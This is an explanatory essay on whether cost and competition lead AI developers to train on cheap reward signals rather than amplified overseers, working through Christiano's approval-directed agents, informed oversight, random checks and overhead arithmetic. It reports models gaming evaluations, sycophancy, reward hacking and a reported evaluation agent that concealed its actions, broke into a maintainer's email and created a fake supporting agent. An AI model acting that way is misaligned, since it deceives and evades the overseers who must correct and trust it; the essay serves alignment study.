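# Whether cost and competition keep AI developers from training with overseers stronger than the AI

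## What an amplified overseer is and why the safety argument needs one

AI companies train systems such as chatbots and coding agents partly on ratings. A person or another AI rates what the system does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The rater is called the overseer. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe call for an amplified overseer, which has enough time, information and help to judge better than the system it supervises. Researchers call this approach amplified oversight or scalable oversight.

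Careful judgement is slow and expensive compared with clicks from users, ratings from people in a hurry and grades from automatic checkers, which are nearly free. AI companies compete on cost and speed. The safety proposals depend on developers paying for the better judgement, and researchers disagree about whether they will.

### Training on judgements

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. At that stage it can write fluently, but it does not reliably behave as a helpful assistant. People could write out good answers for it to imitate. Google DeepMind's researchers note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that such demonstrations can be costly and do not show how one answer compares with another. Rating the model's own answers is somewhat easier, faster and cheaper. The standard way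 of using such ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs as follows:

1. The model makes an attempt at a task, for instance an answer to a user's question. Usually it makes several.
2. A person rates the attempts, often just by picking the better of two.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these choices, until it can predict how a person would rate an answer that nobody has rated yet.
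4. The main model makes a great many further attempts. The reward model gives each one a number, the reward, and the training algorithm updates the main model's internal parameters so that attempts like the highly rewarded ones become more likely.

Developers need the reward model because training takes far more attempts than people can rate. They also get rewards from AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's output, sometimes against a written list of criteria called a rubric. For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the result, for example by running tests on software. Amplified oversight is for the remaining tasks, where no program can determine whether the work is good and people find it hard to tell.

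The training algorithm uses only the number, so if raters prefer answers that look right, training produces answers that look right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists misleading information and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users instead of answering honestly) as typical results once an AI's work exceeds people's ability to evaluate it. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of sycophancy. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, told reporters in October 2026 that the method is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

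### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano had worked on the problem of the outmatched rater since the 2010s. He started with a design that he describes in *Approval directed agents*, an article on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles. In this design, a human named Hugh oversees an AI agent named Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Hugh understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and answers with a number between 0 and 1.

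Christiano calls this an approval-directed agent. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks whatever action leads to a particular outcome. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed program plays the moves that Hugh considers good after long thought.

Suppose a user has firmly told an AI to switch itself off, and the AI calculates that it could serve the user better by staying on. A goal-directed agent has a reason to resist, whereas an approval-directed agent has to predict what the user would think of resistance, and the user would fairly obviously disapprove. Christiano makes this argument for the safety of approval-directed agents in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, and it extends to lying, seizing resources and hiding mistakes. An overseer who understood such actions would disapprove of them, so the agent does not take them. The argument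 depends on that understanding, because an overseer's disapproval of lying offers no protection if the overseer would not recognise a lie.

The design also limits Arthur's ability to that of the weaker of the two, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would mistake for a blunder, Arthur predicts a low rating and plays something else. If Hugh is the better player, Arthur may fail to find the strong move or to foresee that Hugh would like it.

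Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh gains more by overseeing Arthur than by doing the work himself. Arthur usually acts on a prediction of Hugh's ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. The prediction can be of how Hugh would rate an action if he had powerful computers, many assistants, the benefit of hindsight, and more time to think than would be practical for someone who had to make the decision. Hugh can also rate very small choices, such as which lines of play to explore, and billions of these well-considered choices could add up to a system much smarter than he is.

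None of this makes a fixed Hugh strong enough to oversee every future Arthur, so Christiano proposes improving the two together. Developers start with a simple agent and a simple overseer. Once Arthur is useful, it can advise Hugh, who becomes a better overseer and can train a better Arthur. Alternatively, Arthur can oversee its more powerful successor itself. The simple overseers at the start need to approve of the move to stronger overseers and recognise real improvements. They do not need to judge the whole future of the world, which Christiano thinks an overseer would have to do to give a powerful goal-directed agent the right goal.

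### Several hours on a one-minute decision

In another Arbital essay, on the efficiency of safe AI, Christiano describes how a strengthened Hugh would oversee an agent. The agent makes a decision in one minute. Hugh then spends several hours evaluating it and asks hundreds of questions of AI assistants, each as capable as the agent. One assistant might look for ways the decision could go wrong, another might check a factual claim, and a third might argue that the first one's objection is mistaken. Hugh can also inspect the agent's internal state, as far as anyone can read it.

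No assistant in this example is smarter than the agent. The overseer has the advantage because it uses more thinking. Its three hundred one-minute queries add up to three hundred times the thinking that went into the decision, not counting the human's own hours. That extra thinking is also why people worry about the cost.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines amplified oversight by its aim rather than by a procedure. A human's feedback on an output should be as good as it would be if the human understood all the AI's reasons for the output and could reflect on it without limit. In the paper's example, an expert lawyer would need so long to verify a contract of several thousand pages that even a single rating would be prohibitively expensive. If a second AI that has learned to find flaws points to a few lines, the lawyer can quickly say whether the flaw is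 real. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists the main mechanisms researchers have proposed: AI critics like this one; debate, in which two AIs attack each other's answers before a human judge; recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, which use already trained AIs to help oversee the next ones; and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles.

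### The condition

How good does the overseer have to be? Christiano's essay on efficiency contains an exact, if informal, answer. Let A(a) be the deliberated approval of an action a, meaning the rating that the amplified overseer gives it after full consideration. Let V(a) be the action's true value, which reflects its full impact on what people care about. Nobody can measure V directly. Training on A in its place loses nothing if

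𝔼[A(a) | e] = 𝔼[V(a) | e], for every action a and any evidence e that the agent has.

Here 𝔼[ · | e] is the expected value given the evidence e. The agent picks the action with the highest expected A. If the two sides of the equation are equal for every action, that action also has the highest expected V, so the agent behaves as it would if it maximised V itself. The equation is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary, since adding the same bonus to every rating would break the equality without changing the agent's choices. The safety argument also requires that the agent's training signal come from this overseer or faithfully track the overseer's ratings. The equation and this requirement on the training signal together make up the amplified-overseer condition.

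The equation does not require the overseer to know the truth. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in the left box. The overseer has the same evidence, gathers more and thinks for longer. The AI might see a two-thirds chance that the overseer ends up 95% sure of the left box and a one-third chance that the overseer ends up only 20% sure. Those estimates average out to 70%, so the AI chooses the same box whether it predicts the overseer's judgment or the diamond's location. By the law of iterated expectations, sound estimates from more evidence must average out to the sound estimate from less. The overseer therefore needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. Christiano thinks this makes a massive difference to feasibility, because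 people can attempt such a review today with AI assistants, whereas nobody can do the reflection needed to evaluate a distant future.

Knowing everything the AI knows is still a lot to ask of an overseer. If the agent has seen that the left box is empty and the overseer has not, the agent can expect a high rating for a worthless choice. Researchers call the task of preventing this informed oversight. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, and one where even an overseer smarter than the agent can fail, because the agent may have had thoughts on the way to its answer that the overseer never has. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of the entry, gives the example of an agent that hands in a partly filled Sudoku grid, which is valuable only if it agrees with some solution of the whole puzzle. An agent that has solved the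 puzzle knows whether it does, but an overseer who sees only the filled squares may have to solve the puzzle to find out.

Christiano replies that the process that rates an action can be far larger than the process that chose it, and that the overseer's assistants are as capable as the agent, so together they can plausibly discover whatever the agent discovered. He says it is not obvious that they will, but he calls it a realistic goal.

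An overseer who knows enough can also rate actions on the wrong scale. Suppose Arthur gives a bridge a 1% chance of collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and all others a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. These ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes that Hugh penalize a wrong crossing severely and needless caution only slightly, and give full marks for crossing only when Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

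Even with perfect ratings, an AI may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with high ratings during training, and keep pursuing it in new situations where it would no longer be rated highly. The DeepMind researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and treat it as separate from the other problem they identify, a flawed reward. Amplified oversight addresses the flawed reward.

### Three ways to fall short

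The overseer may be too weak. Christiano expects real reviews to last perhaps a week, which may not leave the human well enough informed to judge. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) makes a more pessimistic case. The essay, by a researcher, supports the idea of approval-direction but rejects Christiano's methods for achieving it, mainly iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It argues that an AI that invents new nanotechnology will consider plans in terms that no present-day supervisor has heard of, and that a copy of the supervisor's judgement inside the AI would not help assess them.

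A strong overseer may see too few cases. The same essay says a person considers several plans a second in ordinary life, and estimates that a useful amount of advanced AI work would require billions or trillions of plan evaluations. Nobody can hire enough people to do that many, so a learned substitute, such as a reward model, has to stand in for the overseer almost everywhere. The danger is in the cases where its ratings differ from the overseer's. Christiano proposes consulting the overseer on a small fraction of attempts and using the results to correct the learned reward on the rest.

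The reward may instead come from a cheap signal, which Christiano labels R. His examples are how much money the agent earned and whether a human pressed the reward button. A user's thumbs-up also counts. A company could employ excellent overseers to review its models before release and still train them on R.

Cost affects all three. A stronger overseer costs more per judgement, wider coverage requires more judgements, and a developer who trains on R avoids these costs.

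### What a superficial overseer produces

Cost pressure would matter much less for safety if a poor overseer produced nothing worse than a poor agent. Christiano made a similar claim in *Approval directed agents*, under the heading "Fail gracefully". If Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and evaluated actions only superficially, Christiano wrote, the agent, Arthur, would behave lackadaisically rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the problem. If Arthur were smarter than Hugh expected, the only loss would be that Arthur didn't use some of his intelligence. By contrast, a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the error and work against its users.

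The claim is plausible for an agent that considers a handful of ordinary actions, but it seems less plausible for one that searches widely for the highest rating. Every overseer makes mistakes, so if the agent considers enough actions, the overseer will rate some of them highly by mistake. This happens more often when the overseer is superficial or the search is stronger. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way that its designers did not want. Christiano acknowledged the danger in *Abstract approval-direction*, where he considers actions so heavily optimised for approval that just looking at them would distort a person's judgement. He added that some AI safety researchers think this is enough reason to abandon the approach.

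Experience since then has supported the worry. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that cheat, lie and even manipulate people for high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly. These models are not approval-directed agents in Christiano's original sense, so their behaviour does not refute what he wrote about Arthur. But it does suggest that companies should not expect the systems they now build to fail as mildly as he described.

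Christiano's early essay distinguishes two kinds of agent. One treats Hugh's rating as a target and does whatever raises it. The other is approval-directed internally, meaning that it also chooses its steps of reasoning by asking whether Hugh would approve of them. Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own judgement, so this agent never starts one, even if the search would end in a top rating. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* draws a similar contrast, which it credits to the researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to maximise a human's future evaluation has a reason to brainwash the human, but an agent that submits its plans to the human's present judgement does not, because the human has not yet been brainwashed and dislikes the plan.

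Nobody has shown how to train the second kind reliably. Christiano thought the most important question to follow up was probably whether an intelligent agent could do without internal goal-directed reasoning. At first he doubted that developers could get such an agent by trial and error, which selects for results and gives little control over the reasoning behind them. He later came to think it could probably work. RLHF rewards outputs, so as long as developers use it, an overseer too hurried to notice a trick will reward it, and the agent will learn to repeat it.

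## The case that developers will train on cheap signals instead

Each judgement from a careful overseer costs money and takes time. Training needs a great many judgements, and some competitors will not pay for them. Any one of these four pressures could be enough to keep a developer from meeting the amplified-overseer condition.

Christiano conceded part of this early on. His *Efficient feedback* calls the expense of human feedback "a particularly hard constraint for AI control". At the time, he used "AI control" to mean keeping AI systems doing what people want. He thought systems tend to be easier to control when people interact with them more during training, so the methods he favoured needed a lot of human time. He also warned that the expense might remain an obstacle in the long term and that it was already holding back experiments.

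### Price

A user's thumbs-up costs the developer almost nothing. In the review Christiano imagined, Hugh asks three hundred questions of assistants as capable as the agent. That review costs at least three hundred times as much as the decision under review, not counting Hugh's pay.

A company that finds strong oversight too expensive can train on clicks instead, or it can keep human overseers but shorten their reviews, give them fewer assistants or hire people with less expertise. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the weaker oversight, because the company could still honestly say it employs human overseers. But if those overseers no longer find out what the agent knows, their ratings stop matching the true value of its actions, and the condition is no longer met.

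In the comments on an essay by Christiano about designing rewards, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, pointed out that the overseer probably takes more compute than other developers' reward functions, and asked why this would not make the method uncompetitive. (A reward function is whatever computes the reward. In a game it can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a draw.) Christiano replied that the extra compute is acceptable only if the developer needs few enough evaluations. If the overseer takes ten times as much compute as the policy (the agent in training), the developer has to consult the overseer less than a tenth as often as the agent acts.

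Suppose that training consists of N attempts and that each costs c, including a cheap reward. A judgement by the overseer costs k times as much as an attempt, and the developer buys judgements on a fraction ε of the attempts, called the checking rate. The judgements then cost N × ε × k × c altogether. Dividing by N × c, the cost of training without them, gives

overhead = k × ε.

With k = 10, the overseer adds 1,000% to the cost of training if it judges every attempt, 100% if it judges one in ten, and 10% if it judges one in a hundred. The limit in Christiano's reply is the 100% case, where the overseer costs as much as the rest of training. A company unwilling to pay double has to have the overseer judge far fewer than one attempt in ten.

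Ten is also a low value for k. The table adds Christiano's three hundred queries and a hypothetical case in which an expert charges $100 to review an attempt that cost one cent.

| Cost of a judgement, in attempts (k) | All attempts judged | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 30,000% | 3,000% | 300% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000% | 100,000% | 10,000% | 1,000% |

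Dai also objected that an agent trained by a stronger overseer might be worse at finding good actions once trained. An agent that learns from a simple reward function may end up with an accurate model of that function, which it can use to search quickly for actions that score well. If the reward comes from an overseer that uses ten times as much computation as the agent, the agent can run only a rough model of the overseer. Testing each candidate action still takes more computation than with a simple reward function, so the agent tests fewer of them. Dai added that the agent's rules of thumb for finding good actions might also be worse, because the objective is more complicated and representing it leaves fewer artificial neurons for everything else.

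Suppose two agents can each use 1,000 units of computation on a decision. If testing an action takes one unit with the simple reward and five with the model of the overseer, the first agent can compare 1,000 actions and the second only 200. Checking less often during training does not close this gap, because the second agent needs its model of the overseer for every decision. The formula for overhead omits this extra computation. But an agent that compares fewer actions will also find fewer of the overseer's mistakes, so part of the lost performance may be a gain in safety, though customers are unlikely to pay extra for it.

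### Delay

Hiring more reviewers does not make any single review faster. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates in sequence, and each must wait for at least one judgement that takes three hours. The waiting adds up to 3,000 hours, or about four months, even if the company has unlimited reviewers and checks only a tiny fraction of attempts. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a reason to use a faster signal even if careful judgement were free.

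The developer could keep training during the reviews, but the ratings would then apply to an earlier version of the agent. *Efficient feedback* notes that the agent's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep supplying new feedback. An old rating still helps train a reward model, but it is less relevant to what the agent does now. If the agent has discovered a trick in the meantime, the reward model may keep rewarding that trick until the next reviews come back.

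Some consequences of an agent's decisions take much longer to appear than any review takes. Christiano mentions a time horizon of forty years, and nobody can train an agent by waiting that long to see how its decisions turn out. He wants the overseer to predict the long-term effects and include them in the rating, perhaps after seeing the short-term results. This makes the overseer's work harder and slower than the alternative of rewarding something the developer can measure within a week, such as whether the user came back.

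### Number

Developers of image classifiers can label a collection of pictures once and use the labels to train many models. *Efficient feedback* explains why ratings are harder to reuse. If people rate a question-answering system's answers, the ratings apply only to those answers, and the next system gives different ones. An agent in a complicated environment also gets into situations that earlier agents never encountered. Developers may therefore need new ratings for every model, and several rounds of them during training.

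Developers also need more judgements from overseers as training runs grow. *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown and McAleer) presents Stephen McAleer's view that alignment requires techniques that scale with the computation spent on reinforcement learning. (Noam Brown gave the talk on McAleer's behalf and disagreed with parts of it.) McAleer counts scalable oversight among the promising candidates, but human reviewers do not scale with computation. If they can supply 10,000 judgements for a training run, they cover 1% of a million attempts but only 0.01% of a hundred million, so their share in training shrinks even if the developer does not cut the oversight budget.

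Reviewers who check few attempts are especially likely to miss rare events. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gives the agent an opportunity to do serious damage. A run of a million attempts contains about ten such opportunities, and reviewers who sample 1% of attempts at random have roughly a 10% chance of seeing any of them. One remedy that *Efficient feedback* lists is active learning, which means choosing the cases where a human judgement would be most informative. The developer then needs an inexpensive way to identify those cases.

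Steven Byrnes arrives at billions or trillions of evaluations in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, far more than any workforce could do. His numbers are much larger because he counts the plans an agent considers while it works, rather than its attempts in training.

At one minute per plan, a reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year can review 120,000 plans. Reviewing a billion plans in a year would take more than 8,000 reviewers, and a trillion would take more than 8 million. If each review took three hours, a trillion plans would require 1.5 billion reviewers. The reviewers would also have to understand plans that the AI represents in its own internal terms, and Byrnes doubts that people could always do this for even one plan.

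A learned substitute therefore has to evaluate the plans. An agent that considers a trillion plans will find some that the substitute rates far too highly, even if such plans are very rare, and nobody is there to overrule those ratings.

### Rivals

A company without competitors could bear all these costs. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) set the goal of building an aligned version of whatever kind of AI works, and keeping it aligned and nearly as efficient as the original as the underlying technology improves. He warned that if researchers cannot do this, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

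The incentive applies even to companies that would prefer the careful overseer. If two companies have equal budgets and one has an overhead of 100%, that company can afford only half as many attempts. Customers can compare the finished products but cannot see the ratings used to train them. The careful company has to accept a weaker product, raise more money or lower its checking rate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argues that if developers limit an AI's intelligence for safety, somebody will copy the design and remove the limit.

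Training on cheap signals can also produce more capable agents. In the exchange with Dai, Christiano describes an action that works well in practice for reasons that are very hard to work out. If the overseer approves only of actions it understands, the agent can never take this one, but a rival who rewards good results gets the benefit of it. Christiano thinks such regularities may be very important to intelligent behaviour, and he says a developer whose overseer cannot predict what the agent can predict will sacrifice competitiveness. Making the agent explain itself, or making the overseer smarter, may not be enough, because a more capable agent will find more sophisticated actions that are just as hard to explain.

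### How the pressures combine

Suppose a more capable agent needs reviews three times as long, and the company trains it on ten times as many attempts. If the company checks the same fraction of attempts, oversight costs thirty times as much in total. If the cost per attempt stays the same, oversight only triples as a share of the training cost, but even that may be more than the company will accept.

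Relieving one pressure tends to increase another. Having more reviewers work in parallel shortens the wait, but the company has to find more qualified people, who may ask for more money. Hurried reviews are cheaper, but a reward model trained on them will make more mistakes and need more frequent correction.

Competition then limits the share of attempts a company can check. If the company can add at most a fraction h to its training costs, it can check at most a fraction h/k of attempts. With k = 300, a company willing to double its training costs can check one attempt in 300, and one willing to add only 10% can check one in 3,000. Suppose the agent uses some trick in one attempt out of every thousand. If checks are random, the agent will make about 300,000 attempts on average at the higher rate, or about 3 million at the lower one, before a reviewer sees the trick. In the meantime, training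 on the reward model will probably make the trick more common.

### What training for high scores produces

Christiano now calls the effects of training for high scores an urgent danger. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both called RLHF a temporary band-aid, because it gives an AI an incentive to score highly and does not teach it to help people.

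Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had given a challenge in a safety evaluation. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and broke into the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in another lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

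*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) paraphrases Christiano as saying that models will by default want high scores in their training environments, especially if companies move quickly. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin reproduce, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect people to build it that way.

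These remarks are good evidence that flawed rewards do harm, but weaker evidence about cost. Christiano does not say that companies chose these rewards to save money on judgement, and an agent that seeks high scores would also seek them from a panel of well-paid experts. An expensive overseer helps only to the extent that it can recognise the agent's tricks. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

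People may not remain the main reviewers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that humans will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI. Reviewers' wages and working hours would then limit oversight much less. But the reviewing systems would have to be reliable, and Christiano points out that AI can obscure what it is doing.

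### From some cheap signals to nothing else

The price of strong oversight and the number of ratings needed are strong reasons to expect developers to use cheap signals for most of training. Delay is another, since most updates cannot wait for a long review. Christiano accepts this, and *Efficient feedback* proposes training a reward model alongside the main system. That can satisfy the amplified-overseer condition if the reward model learns from an amplified overseer and faithfully tracks the overseer's ratings.

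It takes a further step to conclude that developers will drop the strong overseer altogether. Let ε* be the lowest checking rate at which the reward model still tracks the overseer faithfully, and let h again be the highest overhead that the developer will pay. On grounds of cost alone, cheap signals displace the overseer if

k × ε* > h.

With k = 300 again, the overhead is 0.3% if one check per 100,000 attempts is enough, and a rival gains very little by skipping the checks. If the reward model needs one check per 100 attempts, the overhead is 300%, and rivals who skip the checks have a large advantage.

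The four pressures mostly concern k and h, and provide little evidence about ε*. Dai asked whether Christiano had reason to think that reinforcement learning with few real evaluations would be competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Another commenter worried that a few evaluations might not contain enough information to determine the true reward. Both doubts are reasonable, but neither commenter had a measurement. In *AI control on the cheap*, Christiano admits that oversight makes training data more expensive and that the data could be a significant part of a system's total cost. His best guess is still that developers can make the additional burden minimal.

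Two of the objections would remain even if ε* were very small. An agent that has to model a complicated overseer may search less well than one with a simple goal, and an agent that learns from results may find useful actions that no overseer understands. In both cases, the developer who uses cheap signals gets a more capable product. This looks like the most durable part of the case for displacement, although nobody in the exchange estimated how large either effect would be.

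A company can also keep the structure that Christiano recommends, in which a little human judgement steers a lot of automatic training, but use a cheap signal for that judgement. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with learning Spanish, and the agent's reward is the user's exam results. User satisfaction adjusts the reward function over time, so that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of automatic learning. But users may be satisfied with answers that an amplified overseer would reject after careful review.

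Competing AI companies have so far produced models that cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, ran agents through 25 scenarios to see how often they exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

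All four companies compete with one another, and two of the leaders had the lowest cheating rates, so a company can evidently stay among the leaders and still train against cheating. Gray Swan's test does not show how they achieved those rates. A developer might get a low rate by fixing its automatic checks, without paying for any careful review, and a model that recognises the test may cheat less on it than in real use.

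## The case that expensive oversight can add little to the cost of training

Christiano thinks a developer can use a very expensive overseer and still spend little more than a rival who trains on a cheap reward signal. *AI control on the cheap*, on Arbital, explains how a small random sample of the overseer's judgements can correct the cheap signal. He aims for a "modest additive overhead" that doesn't depend on how complex the task is or how capable the AI is.

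Christiano does not think the overhead has to be zero. He suspects that society can coordinate well enough, and has enough other safeguards, to cope if aligned AI costs 10% more or even twice as much. Elsewhere he has suggested that people could keep checking a system while it is in use if they can tolerate an overhead below 1%. He still recommends aiming for no overhead, because he expects many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies to be completely impractical.

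### What the overseer has to teach

The overseer's long reviews serve only to produce training data. Once the agent has learned to predict the ratings, it acts without waiting for a review. A company that spends an extra $10 million on oversight during training and then answers ten billion requests adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each. Dai's objection still applies, since an agent that must model a complicated overseer may need more computation per decision. Christiano's claim that using the agent costs nothing extra depends on this effect being small.

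He also argues that the number of expensive judgements depends on how hard people's preferences are to learn, beyond the task itself. A coding agent needs a vast amount of practice to program well, but it can get most of that from existing code and automatic tests. The overseer only has to teach it what the tests leave out, such as not to delete a failing test or hide a bug from the user. If those lessons are about equally hard to learn for simple and difficult programs, the cost of oversight stays the same while the rest of the training budget grows.

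*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that fifteen minutes to five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough to teach agents most of a set of Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, without access to the usual reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. But a person can see at a glance whether a backflip looks right, so each judgement took little time and the preference was simple. The experiment provides little evidence about how many judgements an agent needs to learn what a careful reviewer thinks of a long contract.

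The overseer can itself be an AI. Christiano points out that if researchers can build an AI that is aligned but only 10% as efficient as its rivals, they can use it to oversee the training of an efficient one. Checking one attempt would then cost roughly as much as making ten, so checking 1% of attempts would add about 10% to the cost of training.

### Random checks after the decision

Developers usually collect data, train a system on it and then release the system. This can go wrong if the world changes after the data was collected, or if the system has learned to rely on a pattern that holds only in that data. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes that the system keep learning while people use it. After each decision, a random draw determines whether the overseer reviews it. He calls this counterfactual oversight because in nearly every case the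 system acts on a prediction of what the overseer would say if asked.

Decisions must be chosen for review at random after the agent has made them, and the agent must be unable to predict which will be chosen. The agent then cannot behave well only on the ones that will be reviewed. Because the reviewed decisions are a fair sample of all decisions, an agent that does well on them must also do well on the rest. Christiano considers this more protection than most systems need, and he would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose the decisions with a cryptographically secure random number generator.

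The arrangement also relieves some of the time pressure on reviews, because the agent does not wait for the overseer, who can take hours over a decision made in a second. In one of Christiano's illustrations, each decision has a 0.001% chance of review, so one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. However, the guarantee only covers behaviour common enough to appear in the sample.

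### Correcting the cheap reward

To use such a sample in training, Christiano suggests a simple rule. Every attempt earns the cheap reward R. With probability ε, the developer also consults the overseer, who gives the deliberated approval A, and adds (A − R)/ε to the reward. For any given attempt, the expected reward is

(1 − ε) × R + ε × [R + (A − R)/ε] = R + (A − R) = A.

The agent's average reward is therefore the same as if the overseer judged every attempt. This holds however bad the cheap signal is, as long as the chance of a check depends only on things the formula accounts for.

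Suppose an attempt gets R = 1 from the cheap signal but would get A = 0 from the overseer. With a checking rate of 1%, its reward is 1 if unchecked and 1 − 100 = −99 if checked, so the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0. A real success, with R = A = 1, gets 1 whether or not it is checked. Dividing the correction, A − R, by the checking rate, ε, makes each checked attempt also count for the 99 similar ones that nobody checked.

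Checking so rarely makes the training signal noisy. If the agent makes 100 such attempts, there is a 37% chance that the overseer sees none of them, and training then rewards all 100. For a single attempt, the correction has variance (A − R)² × (1 − ε)/ε. This is zero when the cheap signal agrees with the overseer, and otherwise grows rapidly as the checking rate falls. A developer with a good cheap signal can therefore check much less often than one with a poor signal.

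Christiano also suggests replacing R with a reward model that predicts the overseer's rating from all available information, including R. Every attempt then receives the prediction A′ as its reward, and a checked attempt also receives (A − A′)/ε. The expected reward is still A, but the noise now depends on how well the model predicts. If the model's root-mean-square error is s, the correction's variance is roughly s²/ε.

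Christiano's rule of thumb is to set ε about equal to s, which reduces the variance to about s. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 would mean checking 1% of attempts. If k = 300, however, those checks would add 300% overhead, and staying within 10% would require a typical error of about 0.0003. A developer can also check less often than the rule suggests and rely on the noise averaging out over many attempts. How well that works depends on how rare the cheap signal's mistakes are.

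### How many checks a rare hack needs

Let a fraction p of attempts be hacks, with R = 1 and A = 0, and let the cheap signal be right about all the others. The correction is then −1/ε with probability p × ε, and otherwise zero. Its mean is −p and its mean square is p/ε, so its variance is

p/ε − p².

Over N attempts, the overseer makes about m = ε × N checks. The average correction is an estimate of −p, and when hacks and checks are both rare its standard error is about √(p/m). As a share of p, the error is

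1/√(p × m).

For a relative error of 30%, p × m has to be about 11, so the overseer has to find about 11 hacks. The table shows how many checks that takes and how much they add to the cost of training if each check costs as much as 300 attempts.

| Share of attempts that are hacks | Checks needed | Overhead, 10 million attempts | Overhead, 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 3.3% | 0.03% |
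| 0.1% | 11,000 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 110,000 | 330% | 3.3% |

The number of checks needed to measure a hack of a given frequency does not depend on the length of the training run. A company can make a hundred times as many attempts without adding checks, so oversight becomes a smaller share of its costs. This is the best argument for Christiano's additive overhead, and it answers part of the worry that human reviewers cannot keep up with growing computation.

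Rare hacks remain expensive to catch, and they can be the ones that matter most. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano assumes that a learner makes few mistakes but makes them at the worst possible moments. If it receives feedback on 1% of its decisions, it makes 100 bad decisions on average for each mistake that gets a low rating, so ten such mistakes mean about a thousand bad decisions.

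In his view, the biggest reason for a significant checking rate is apparently the need to catch mistakes before they do too much damage. That need sets the lower limit on checking, rather than a lack of information, because an agent that understands people well could predict most of an overseer's ratings after very few examples. A company that builds a writing assistant may be able to accept a thousand bad decisions, but a company whose agent runs a power grid may not be able to accept one.

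### Training makes the hacks more common

The table holds p constant, but training on the cheap signal can raise it, because a hack gets as much reward as an honest success and is often easier to find.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called hacks. They find two causes. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share tends to strengthen the push towards more hacks. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers, because the same model parameters produce all three.

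In one of their simulations, correctness rose throughout when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when the share was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. They also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

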